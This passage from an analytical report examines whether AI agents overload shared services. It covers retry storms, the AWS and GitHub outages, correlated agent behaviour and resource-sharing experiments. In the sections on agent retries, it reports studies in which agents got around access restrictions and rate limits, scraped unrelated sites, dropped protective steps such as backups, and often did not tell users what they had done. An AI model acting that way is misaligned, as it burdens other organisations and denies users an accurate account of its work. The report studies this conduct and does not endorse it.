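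This remedy needed no central authority, but most senders had to adopt it. That was feasible because many of them ran the same few operating systems, whose developers could build the rules in. The rules also apply to agents' packets, but they don't limit how many new requests an agent makes after an error, and no equally widespread rule does.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a defect in AWS's automation removed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy of the program that updates these addresses had fallen behind and overwrote a new set with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, so customers and many of Amazon's own services could no longer connect to the database. Engineers identified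 the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am.

The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 pm, almost 12 hours longer. One system that depended on the database managed the physical servers behind EC2, which rents virtual machines to customers. The system kept a lease on each server, a temporary record that had to be renewed. It could not start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. While the database was unreachable, the leases gradually expired.

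When the database recovered, the management system tried to renew the leases of servers across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes this as congestive collapse and says its engineers had no established procedure for ending it. At 4:14 am they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

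By then a large backlog of network settings had built up, so some new machines started without working connections. As a result, the health checks of the load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, repeatedly removed healthy equipment and returned it to service. This switching put more load on the checking system. At 9:36 am engineers turned off the automatic removal. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, had meanwhile lost machines that it couldn't replace. People calling companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was also down for hours.

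The failure was metastable for only part of those 12 hours. The lease system was stuck for a little under two hours before engineers began the measures that freed it, and they spent much of the remaining time clearing backlogs and cautiously lifting limits. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and most of the disruption was confined to one region. AWS did not attribute any of the failure to AI agents. Conventional recovery software was enough to cause the collapse, because it attempted more work than it could finish in time.

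### How long metastable failures last

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. These failures included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers responded by reducing the load directly, for example by refusing requests.

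Of the 18 incidents in their list with a stated duration, only two lasted more than a day. An AWS outage in 2011 lasted 67 hours, and an IBM outage in 2021 lasted 74. The researchers searched mainly for serious failures and often had to infer the mechanism from incomplete reports, so their list can't be used to estimate how often an overload becomes metastable. But the durations suggest that engineers usually break the loop within hours, even when it has disabled services at a major cloud company.

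### Do agents make retry storms worse?

Conventional clients usually follow a fixed rule for when and how often to repeat a request. But an agent that meets an error may try again, use another tool, follow a different set of stored instructions or devise a new plan, as *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. Trying again adds load to the service that failed, and the other responses can shift load elsewhere.

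*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run in which an agent was asked for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. The agent wrote a program to guess other addresses on the site, then tried search engines, at least one of which temporarily blocked it, and an archive of old web pages. It also found the researcher's GitHub account and wrote a program to collect every text file there. A conventional client would have reported the error or repeated the request a few times, but the agent sent extra traffic to several organisations that had nothing to do with the missing file.

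Jha and colleagues then tested this behaviour systematically by placing agents in isolated computing environments with seven kinds of ordinary error, including missing files, denied permissions and web pages that refused access. They ran several agent products with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, although most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. A language model graded the behaviour using categories that human experts had reviewed. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (about 65%), the agent did something the grader rated a medium or high safety risk. In about half of these cases, the agent did not tell the user what it had done, which could lengthen the detection lag.

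That headline figure covers many actions that have little to do with overload, such as reading private files. In the most relevant scenario, a website returned a "too many requests" error, which should prompt a client to slow down. In 44 of 72 runs with GPT-5, however, the grader recorded medium- or high-severity circumvention of access restrictions. The rate depended heavily on the software around the model. The grader recorded this behavior in 2 of 18 runs with OpenAI's Codex and 17 of 18 with another product, HAL Generalist Agent. These samples are small, but they suggest that developers can change how an agent responds to a request to slow down.

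*The Detour Is the Danger* provides evidence that agents' response to a failure also depends on what fails. Ma and colleagues gave agents tasks with a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it, and then caused tools to fail. The experiment had 756 runs with seven models. When the failure affected the protective step, agents continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs that ended normally, compared with 9 of 247 when failures occurred at random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so the user could easily have missed the missing protection.

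Both studies show that agents often look for a way around an obstacle. Neither measured how much traffic the agents created or put many agents on one overloaded service, so the claim that this behavior would lead to a larger retry storm is an inference.

One reason to take that inference seriously is that an agent's retries can multiply those of the software beneath it. Suppose a program library makes four attempts before it reports an error, and the agent then tries the same step six times. The service receives up to 24 attempts for one original request. If all its clients behaved this way, then by the retry formula a service with a capacity of 300 requests per second could get stuck in overload with demand of just 12.5 original requests per second. An agent's retries may also have no fixed maximum, as the retry loops in Khan's catalogue of overruns illustrate.

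Agents also have some advantages over conventional clients. They often take seconds to choose their next action, while a simple program can resend a request within milliseconds. That delay may give the service time to clear its backlog before the retries arrive, though it does not reduce their number. An agent can also read in an error message that it should retry in an hour, and work on another part of its task until then. Operators can instruct agents to do this.

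Instructions may not be enough, since agents in a further experiment by Ma and colleagues sometimes planned to continue even after receiving proof that a protective check had failed. Controls outside the agent worked better. Another 864 runs compared agents with and without software that blocked any unprotected action, and all 97 violations occurred in the runs without it. A cap on retries could work the same way, although the experiment did not test one.

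Such a cap would be especially important if the overloaded service were the one running the agents' models. An agent that can't reach its model can't read an error message or decide to wait, so the ordinary software around it controls when it tries again, as happened with artlu's failed file. Even the most careful model could not help at that point. Whether the provider could recover while thousands of stalled agents retried would depend on the retry settings their developers had chosen.

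## Has demand from many agents already brought down shared services?

Demand from AI agents helped overload the code-hosting site GitHub several times in 2026. The two worst overloads, both in August, lasted about 11 and 8 hours, and GitHub blamed them on its own failure to add capacity in time. Most of the extra demand seems to have been work that developers wanted, so these outages are better evidence that many agents can overload a shared service than that the agents were reckless.

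### GitHub's growth

GitHub, which hosts code and runs automated jobs such as tests, began a plan in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026 it had decided that it needed to prepare for 30 times its current scale (GitHub, 2026, *An update on GitHub availability*). The company said the main driver was a change in how people build software, and that work done through agents had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

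Monthly commits on GitHub rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, or about 20% a month, according to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026). At that rate, commits would grow tenfold in a little over a year and thirtyfold in about 19 months. Merged pull requests grew more slowly, from about 90 million a month to 130 million. These figures combine the work of agents and people, so the agents' share is unknown.

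A single pull request puts load on many systems. GitHub has to store the code, check whether it conflicts with other changes, confirm permissions, update its search index, notify people and often start Actions jobs. When pull requests increase, the system with the least spare capacity fails first, and others that depend on it may fail too.

### The February overload

An overload on 9 February began with updates to two popular applications that make many requests to GitHub's servers. GitHub reports in *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues* that the new versions accidentally generated more than ten times as much read traffic as before. The load grew gradually as users installed them.

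On 7 February, GitHub also released a new AI model. GitHub lacked the capacity to offer it to every customer, and because the release was restricted, it began refreshing its stored copies of users' settings every 2 hours instead of every 12. This caused no trouble over the weekend, but on Monday the usual peak in traffic, further installations of the two applications and another model release together overwhelmed a database that handled logins. Engineers quickly identified the settings change as one cause, but took much longer to find out why read traffic kept rising. They also lacked controls precise enough to block only the excess traffic.

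GitHub does not describe either application as an AI agent, but the case shows that an update to widely used software can unintentionally multiply its demand by ten. An update to a popular agent product could do the same.

### Three overloads in August

On 6 August, GitHub Actions was disrupted for 10 hours and 42 minutes. GitHub's availability report for August (2026) traces the failure to a routine software update that briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic moved to other sites, which were already so busy that the extra traffic overloaded them. Engineers removed the update and confirmed that its contents were harmless. An old bug then slowed recovery by giving machines jobs that were no longer valid. The machines kept retrying these jobs instead of starting real ones, and the backlog grew.

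The outage of 17 August lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and affected far more of GitHub. According to GitHub's incident report (2026), traffic rose to a new peak and a helper program that carries network traffic reached its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's software should have started more copies of the helper program, but the rule for adding copies was based only on the main service. The overload spread to four load balancers in a data centre in the central United States, and then to the login checks that many services share. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of archive and raw file downloads.

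Engineers moved some traffic to Northern Virginia, but slow replies from one internal address triggered a hidden bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor. The editor began repeating its requests for the temporary credentials that users need for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. These requests rose from the usual 7,000–9,000 per second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub's services recovered after about three hours, but the credential service took almost four and a half hours longer. Engineers ended the surge by refusing the requests and then gradually allowing them again.

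The credential service seems to have suffered a metastable failure, since retries kept it overloaded after the original fault ended. But the retries came from an ordinary bug in the editor, and GitHub does not report that any agent chose to send them. Copilot continued to work through GitHub's own app and command-line tool.

GitHub wrote in its blog post that neither of these outages resulted from a code or configuration change, but in its incident report for that day it blamed a misconfigured rule. Both can be true, because the rule was already wrong and did no harm until traffic rose high enough.

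The third overload, on 26 August, lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. A burst of events reached a database already close to its limit during the daily peak. Actions had no circuit breaker to reduce incoming work automatically, and engineers first set their manual limits slightly too high to protect the database. GitHub attributed the overload to shared infrastructure that had not kept up with the growth of Actions.

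In a smaller incident earlier that month, a protective limit itself caused errors. According to GitHub's report on the 3 August incident (2026), Copilot clients began requesting the list of available models more often, which pushed an internal service past its rate limit. The errors affected about 4,066 users within one hour, although the models themselves were working normally.

### How much agents contributed

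GitHub attributes its growth largely to agents. It says the growth "explains the pressure on our systems, but it does not excuse" the August outages. GitHub has responded by adding capacity, which fits that explanation. By August it had added more than 3 million processor cores and installed as much hardware as the power supply in its existing data centres allowed. It was also moving its work to Azure, the cloud service of its parent company, Microsoft.

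Some outside critics put even more of the blame on GitHub. Gergely found in *The Pulse*, a newsletter issue for software engineers, that GitHub's load had risen about 3.5 times over two years, which most services should be able to handle. In 2025, months before GitHub started its own plan for a tenfold increase, a former Google engineer had told him that colleagues were preparing for ten times as much code. Gergely also notes that GitHub's competitors GitLab and Bitbucket went down less often.

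That comparison is limited because Gergely gives no load figures for the competitors and only presumes that they faced similar growth. He also wrote in the spring, before GitHub's monthly commits doubled. He acknowledges that GitHub had to change systems more than ten years old while moving to Azure, which makes sudden growth harder to handle. The most likely explanation is that agents used up GitHub's spare capacity sooner than the company expected, and that better planning would have prevented at least some of the outages.

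Many other incidents had little to do with demand. GitHub's availability reports for June, July and August 2026 describe 19 incidents. Heavy traffic or a lack of spare capacity helped to start six of them. Most of the others began with faulty settings, software bugs, an expired certificate or a failure at a supplier. GitHub attributed none of the 19 to misbehaving agents.

GitHub's reliability also did not worsen steadily as demand grew. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026), which collects the notices on GitHub's status page, counts 135 hours with an open incident in April, 75 in August, and between 34 and 54 in every other month from May to October. An open incident can be minor, so these are not counts of hours when GitHub was completely down.

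GitHub's own monthly reports cover fewer incidents and show no steady trend either. They list two for January 2026, six for February 2026 and ten for April 2026. *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) lists eight for October. GitHub seems to have added capacity fast enough to prevent a steady decline but not further overloads. On 21 October, increased load on the system that passes events between GitHub's services delayed pull requests and other updates for four and a half hours.

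GitHub can also overload itself without any outside agents. On 23 October, a newly published security advisory set off so many automatic checks that they filled the queue for Dependabot, a tool that warns projects about vulnerable software. Engineers solved the problem by limiting the checks to a fixed rate.

### Rationing and outages at AI services

Companies that provide AI models to developers have also struggled with agents' demand. In April 2026 GitHub stopped accepting new customers for three Copilot plans, tightened its usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from one of the cheaper plans. GitHub gave agents as the main reason in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*. Users were running long sessions in parallel, which regularly used far more computing power than the plans were designed for. GitHub warned that without further limits the service would get worse for everyone.

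GitHub rations Copilot with two limits. A session limit protects the service at busy times, and a customer who reaches it has to wait. A weekly limit caps the total tokens a customer can use, but a customer who reaches it may still be able to use models that Copilot selects automatically.

GitHub might have needed some of these restrictions even with plenty of spare machines, because a handful of requests could cost it more than a customer's monthly subscription. A fixed subscription also gives customers little reason to save tokens, since the provider bears the extra cost until the customer reaches a limit.

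The causes of outages at the model providers are less clear. On 16 June, a fault at a provider disrupted Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Copilot for 55 minutes. On 27 August, more than half of requests to another model, Kimi K3, failed at the peak of an incident that lasted just over two hours. On 28 October, a problem at a single provider made six models unreliable and took 1 hour and 15 minutes to resolve. GitHub does not say whether excess demand caused any of these failures, so they are weak evidence that agents have overloaded the companies that run their models.

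In each case, GitHub said other models were still available. During the Kimi K3 failure, Copilot's automatic setting sent requests to a different model. Switching like this could overload the substitute, but GitHub did not report an overload.

### Automated traffic on public pages

Automated programs that read public web pages can disrupt a service without signing in. GitHub's availability report for December 2025 describes a severe spike in traffic, mainly to search pages, that slowed or blocked requests from signed-out users for about half an hour. During a longer incident on 8 June 2026, which lasted just over two hours, about 17% of signed-out requests to the affected pages failed on average, and roughly 34% failed at the peak.

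GitHub blamed the June incident on abusive automated traffic. Signed-in users could keep working because a separate group of servers handles signed-out requests, but some Actions jobs failed because they downloaded files without signing in. Engineers restored the service by identifying the pattern of traffic and blocking it. A small website that runs on one server doesn't have this separation to protect its regular users.

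GitHub says that on 17 August several "scraping attacks", or automated attempts to copy large amounts of data, also complicated its recovery from the August outage. The outage had other causes, but the scraping added requests when the service had the least capacity to spare.

GitHub does not identify who sent the traffic in any of these cases. It could have come from companies collecting text to train AI models, agents looking for information, or people trying to disrupt the site. The agent described in the previous section, which searched several websites for a missing file, would be hard to distinguish from other automated visitors. Without better identification of who sent the traffic, we can't tell how much harm AI agents caused in these incidents, although the traffic clearly burdened other users and GitHub's engineers.

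The same uncertainty applies to an overload of GitHub's search system on 27 April. Gergely puts the outage at six hours, during which pull requests and issues seemed to disappear from the website. GitHub thought a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, had probably attacked it. If so, the overload came from an attack, not from agents overusing the service.

### Was the demand reckless?

Most of the activity behind GitHub's growth was probably useful to someone. Developers asked agents to write code, and projects accepted about 130 million pull requests a month by August. GitHub said long sessions with several agents could "yield great value", even as it restricted them.

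GitHub recorded about 16 commits for every merged pull request in April and about 22 in August. Agents may have been making more failed attempts, which would be a sign of waste. The ratio could also have risen because agents save their work more often than people do, or because developers added more commits without using pull requests. These figures therefore do not show how much work was wasted.

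Even a fair amount of waste would not explain the outages by itself. If a tenth of GitHub's load in August was useless, then with demand growing by 20% a month, removing that tenth would have returned the load to its level about two and a half weeks earlier. Removing half of the load would have returned it roughly to April's level, and GitHub had serious problems in April too.

Useful work can still be reckless if the agent doing it disregards the effect on others. For example, an agent might start hundreds of test jobs at the busiest time of day when they could wait until night. GitHub's reports don't cover such choices, but they show that total demand can use up a large service's spare capacity. Wasteful requests use the same machines as useful ones, so enough reckless agents could have a similar effect.

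### How far the harm reached

The outages of 6 and 17 August did more than inconvenience one company's customers, because software developers across the industry depend on GitHub. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* puts its number of users at 225 million. Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, showed nearly 3,000 reports at one point on 17 August, though that figure does not measure how many people were unable to work.

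Both outages briefly reached the sector level, but neither came close to large-scale harm. Some users had to restart jobs by hand after the 6 August outage. On 17 August, most requests still succeeded, and developers could keep editing code on their own computers. The outages mostly delayed work, and there is no evidence that they deprived the public of an essential service.

The most lasting damage to customers' code that year came from a bug unrelated to capacity. On 23 April, GitHub merged some changes incorrectly, which undid earlier work in 658 projects. GitHub still had the missing changes but could not safely repair every project automatically, so some customers had to restore their code by hand.

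A series of technology outages in November 2026 raised concern that failures had begun to spread between companies. Officials and the companies involved found no link between the outages, so they can't be treated as a single overload that spread.

| Service and date (2026) | Cause | Duration | Who was affected | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub logins, 9 February | Faulty app updates, more frequent settings refreshes and peak traffic | Not stated | Users of services that needed the login database | Service |
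| Copilot plans, from April | Heavy use by agents and rising costs | Not stated | New customers and heavy users | Service |
| GitHub's public pages, 8 June | Abusive automated traffic from unknown senders | 2 h 6 min | Signed-out users and some automated jobs | Service |
| GitHub Actions, 9 July | Overloaded data service | 9 h 18 min | About a tenth of jobs on GitHub's machines, for most of the incident | Service |
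| GitHub Actions, 6 August | Too little headroom during a software update | 10 h 42 min | Developers across the industry | Sector, briefly |
| GitHub, 17 August | Record traffic, a scaling fault and a retry storm | 7 h 47 min | Developers across the industry | Sector, briefly |
| GitHub Actions, 26 August | Burst of events at peak load | 2 h 50 min | Users of Actions and dependent services | Service |
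| GitHub updates, 21 October | Increased load on the event system | 4 h 30 min | Users waiting for pull requests and other updates | Service |
| Six Copilot models, 28 October | Unspecified fault at a model provider | 1 h 15 min | Copilot users who had chosen those models | Service |

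## Would many agents overconsume at the same moment?

GitHub's traffic grew over months, so the company had some time to add capacity, but a surge that arrives within minutes leaves none. The risk from a large population of agents therefore depends on whether their use peaks at the same time, as well as on their average use.

### Why timing matters more than the average

Suppose a million agents share a service that can handle 120,000 active agents at once. If each agent is active 10% of the time, 100,000 are active at once on average, which leaves room for 20,000 more.

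If N agents act independently and each is active with probability p, the variance of the number active is Np(1 − p). Here that is 90,000, so the standard deviation, its square root, is 300. The number of active agents would almost always stay between 99,000 and 101,000. An overload would require a rise of about 67 standard deviations, which is practically impossible.

The picture changes if the agents' activity is correlated. The correlation ρ between two agents is 0 if the activity of one gives no hint about the other, and 1 if they are always active at the same times. Each correlated pair adds a little to the variance, and a million agents form about 500 billion pairs. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive the total:

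variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of only 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 10,000, and the standard deviation rises a hundredfold to about 30,000. Demand then overloads the service if it rises two-thirds of a standard deviation above its average. If demand follows a bell curve, this happens about a quarter of the time, although average demand has not changed.

| Correlation between agents | Standard deviation | Share of time in overload |
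|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | Practically none |
| 0.0001 | About 3,000 | Practically none |
| 0.001 | About 9,500 | About 2% |
| 0.01 | About 30,000 | About 25% |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice by watching two agents. If one is active, the chance that the other is active rises from 10% to 10.9%. But the correlation limits how much adding agents can smooth out swings in the number active. The standard deviation of that number would keep shrinking relative to the average if the agents were independent, but with this correlation it never falls below about 30% of the average.

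The formula gives the size of the swings but not their pattern. The same correlation of 0.01 would arise if the agents acted independently nearly all the time but a shared trigger activated all of them in about one minute out of every 900. Overloads would then be much rarer, but each would bring a million requests, more than eight times what the service can handle.

### What could make agents act together

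Agents that share a model are likely to respond alike to the same information, and many do share one. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying* cites a survey of 906 developers in which 71% of those who regularly used coding agents used Claude Code. The hydrologist who built the platform worries that trading agents will all sell on the same news. But sharing a model is not enough to make agents overconsume at the same moment, because copies that work on different tasks at different hours can have unrelated demand.

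The software around a model can also synchronise agents. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 simulated agents on a circle. Each agent read a description of the others' positions and chose to move forward, move back or stay, with no instruction to line up. Agents using GPT-5.4 mini lined up in all 12 runs where their choices could draw them together if the description was a short numerical summary, but never if it was a histogram. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5, at the stronger of two settings, did the opposite, lining up in every run with histograms and in none with the summary. Moving around a circle is very different from renting servers, but the result suggests that a developer could synchronise agents by accident when choosing a data format, and that changing the model could reverse the effect.

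Agents that reason differently can still act at the same moment if they share a schedule. If a million agents each run a one-minute job every hour, fewer than 17,000 are active on average. But if their owners all set the job to start on the hour, all million start at once.

Many agents can overconsume at once when they react to the same outage, news event or error message. For example, agents that hit a rate limit on calls to a model may all retry together. To prevent these retry storms, *HiveMind* (2026) proposes a single scheduler that handles retries for all agents sharing an account. A shared incentive can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites programs that competed to download AI training text from small code-hosting sites and accidentally took some of the sites down.

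### How alike different models are

A market with several competing models offers less protection if those models make similar choices. Exams give the most evidence on this. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, and if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

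More accurate models may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

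An exam can overstate how likely agents are to overload a resource together. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and two models that make the same legal error won't necessarily make it at the same moment. A closer test is whether agents make the same choice about taking part in something. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to participate, with the aim that a third of the group would. Each prompt included an identifier, a long string of digits irrelevant to the task.

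GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated the identifier as a random number and participated if it was low enough. This worked well when each agent had a different identifier. When all four shared one, they made the same choice in 91% of the Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The groups' average error was 3.5 to 3.8 times what independent choices would produce, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 by the variance formula.

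Separate identifiers did not always help. One common format begins with the time of creation, so agents that start together receive identifiers with the same leading digits. With this format, participation rose from a third to about 95%. Sol and the Gemini models, which come from different companies, also made the same choice in 91–95% of cases when given the same identifiers, compared with 53% expected by chance. The researchers did not test groups that mixed these models.

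### Choosing between servers and roads

Agents can rush to a service when it recovers from an outage. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested agents that each had one job and chose between two simulated servers. In the most revealing test, nine jobs were unfinished with one round left. Server A had just recovered and could process six jobs, and server B could process two. Every agent saw a record of a successful request to A, but the official status report still listed A as down.

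The group of nine agents could have finished eight jobs by using both servers, A and B. Agents using GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly all their requests to A, leaving B idle, and finished about six jobs. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but favoured B, the smaller one, and finished an average of 4.9. The record was correct, and each agent had good reason to use it. But if the other eight agents chose A, the ninth had a two-in-three chance of success there and was certain to succeed at B.

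Telling Haiku and Luna how many competitors remained did not solve the problem. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised Sol's result from 6 jobs to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5 to 7.25. Sol did worse when the whole group got the same number than when it got none. Haiku and Luna still chose A almost unanimously, whether the numbers were different or the same. With only six jobs left, or with a second round to play, Haiku and Luna lost nothing by crowding. Agents can therefore behave identically without harm when there is enough capacity or time.

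A warning about crowding can cause crowding. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents using GPT-5.4 mini chose repeatedly between two identical roads. Travel took 20 minutes on an empty road and up to 100 on a full one, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When the agents got a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded, the average was 64 minutes. After the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96% of the agents used one road and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved over an hour by switching alone, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

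The warning affected other models less, adding about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Allowing GPT-5.4 mini to reason before answering reduced its average under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning.

Twelve groups of people, with 240 participants in all, did much better, averaging about 62 minutes. Some people consistently followed the report and others did the opposite, which probably helped to balance traffic between the roads. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. A mixed population can thus reduce the crowding from a rush, although in this game the agents' owners would have faced most of the delay.

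### Restraint and scarcity

Other experiments test whether agents hold back when a resource could run out. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these, GovSim. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the group takes more than 50 tons from a full lake, the stock starts to shrink, and below 5 tons it collapses. A run counts as a survival if the stock lasts 12 months.

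The study covered 15 models and two similar scenarios, about grazing and pollution. GPT-4o survived in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Most of the others collapsed within the first month or two. Discussion among the agents reduced overuse by 21%. Groups also lasted longer when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, a method called universalization.

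*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing test with three runs per setting. Large models again kept the lake's fish stock from collapsing, while small ones needed the universalization prompt to do so. In mixed groups, strong models could lead weaker ones to fish more sustainably.

In a newer version, the outcome depended heavily on supply. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs each. Every agent needed seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. In some runs, the agents could also write binding rules as short programs and vote on them. The figures below give the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without an agent starving.

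| Supply of fish | Without self-made rules | With self-made rules |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five agents | 52.5% | 75% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5% | 5% |
| Too little for five agents | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance could still be chance after accounting for the number of comparisons. The failures in the bottom row were partly built into the setup, because fishing alone could not feed everyone. Agents could have survived by removing a member. They often proposed this but usually voted it down. Extended reasoning and a starting reserve of 100 units each raised survival in that row to 27.5%. The 52.5% can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 53.3%, because GovSim's original agents could not starve.

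Evidence from other simulations is mixed. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four agents from the same model family drew on a shared energy reserve. GPT, Gemini and Grok groups all preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet demand, and overdrew it when it refilled more slowly. In *The Energy Society* (2026), however, halving the number of available jobs hurt only some agents. Larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but three small models lasted throughout, and two of those became more efficient.

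GovSim suggests that more capable models are better at restraint. Mori and Johnson report the opposite in a game closer to a server overload, where agents repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a limited resource. With four agents and two units, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested more than the two units available in 72.5% of rounds, while groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the rate would have been 31.25%.

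An overload rate can't establish whether similar reasoning synchronised the agents, as Mori and Johnson suspect. Four independent agents that each made a request 74% of the time would also overload the resource in about 72% of rounds. In related runs with three agents, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. This was true even of a group that had been told to be optimistic, which overloaded the resource 89% of the time because its agents made requests too often. The runs also differed in the personalities and the randomness given to the agents, so model size may not explain the gap.

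*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) finds that the effect of making agents more sophisticated depends on how scarce the shared resource is. Seven agents, running very small and mostly different models, shared a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. When it could serve more than about half of the agents, varied models that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. When it could serve fewer, agents that decided at random did best, and identical agents that learned did worst. But Johnson set the random agents' odds to match the capacity exactly. The learning agents did not know the capacity, so their disadvantage may have come from missing information rather than from greater sophistication.

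All of these experiments leave out much of what determines a real overload. They involve 3 to 50 agents, and most have no prices and no queue in which rejected requests pile up. The server and road games also run in rounds, so every agent acts at the same moment by design. The experiments show that agents often make the same choice when they face the same situation together, but not how often deployed agents face the same situation together. None measured the correlation in real demand, which could be closer to 0.0001 than to 0.01.

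### The San Francisco power cut

A shared trigger, a power cut in San Francisco, overloaded a support system for driverless cars on 20 December 2025. The power cut darkened traffic lights across the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Several robotaxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

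Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for remote confirmation before they proceed. That precaution had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed dark signals more than 7,000 times in a day, and their requests spiked. The resulting backlog left some cars waiting too long for an answer, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service and sent its cars back to their depots in waves.

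Each robotaxi was being cautious, but together they exhausted the support system's capacity to answer their requests. Staffing for the average number of requests would not have been enough, because a single event had put out traffic lights across much of the city at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, adds that some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard for a support system that handles each car separately.

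The harm was limited. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the disabled traffic lights, which suits the company but is plausible given the size of the power cut. Its account does not include the number of requests or the length of the delays. A larger emergency is more worrying. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

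Waymo's main technical fix was to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. This should reduce the number of requests when many would otherwise arrive at once.

### What spreads demand out

The most basic protection is that agents do different tasks. Agents that book travel, test software and answer customers have little reason to be busy in the same minute, and a small group that does act in unison can't overload a large service. In the example of a million agents, suppose 10,000 always acted in unison and the rest acted independently. The synchronised group could raise demand by at most 9,000 above its average, well within the headroom of 20,000. About 22,000 synchronised agents, or 2.2% of the population, would be needed to use up that headroom. A popular agent product could easily have that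 many users on one service, but something would still have to activate them all at once.

Random delays can spread out demand even when every agent responds to the same event. Suppose a news event prompts all million agents to use the service for one minute each. If their software delays each one by a random time of up to ten minutes, about 100,000 are active at any moment, with a standard deviation of 300. This prevents the overload, but agents wait five minutes on average. That would be acceptable for most research or coding tasks, though not for a car stopped at a junction.

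Ordinary software should set the delay, rather than the model trying to be random. When Ezaki and colleagues told agents to choose at random and independently, 61% of the Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous, compared with 18% and 40% expected by chance. In all 768 answers where each agent received its own random number, the models participated if and only if the number was below a third.

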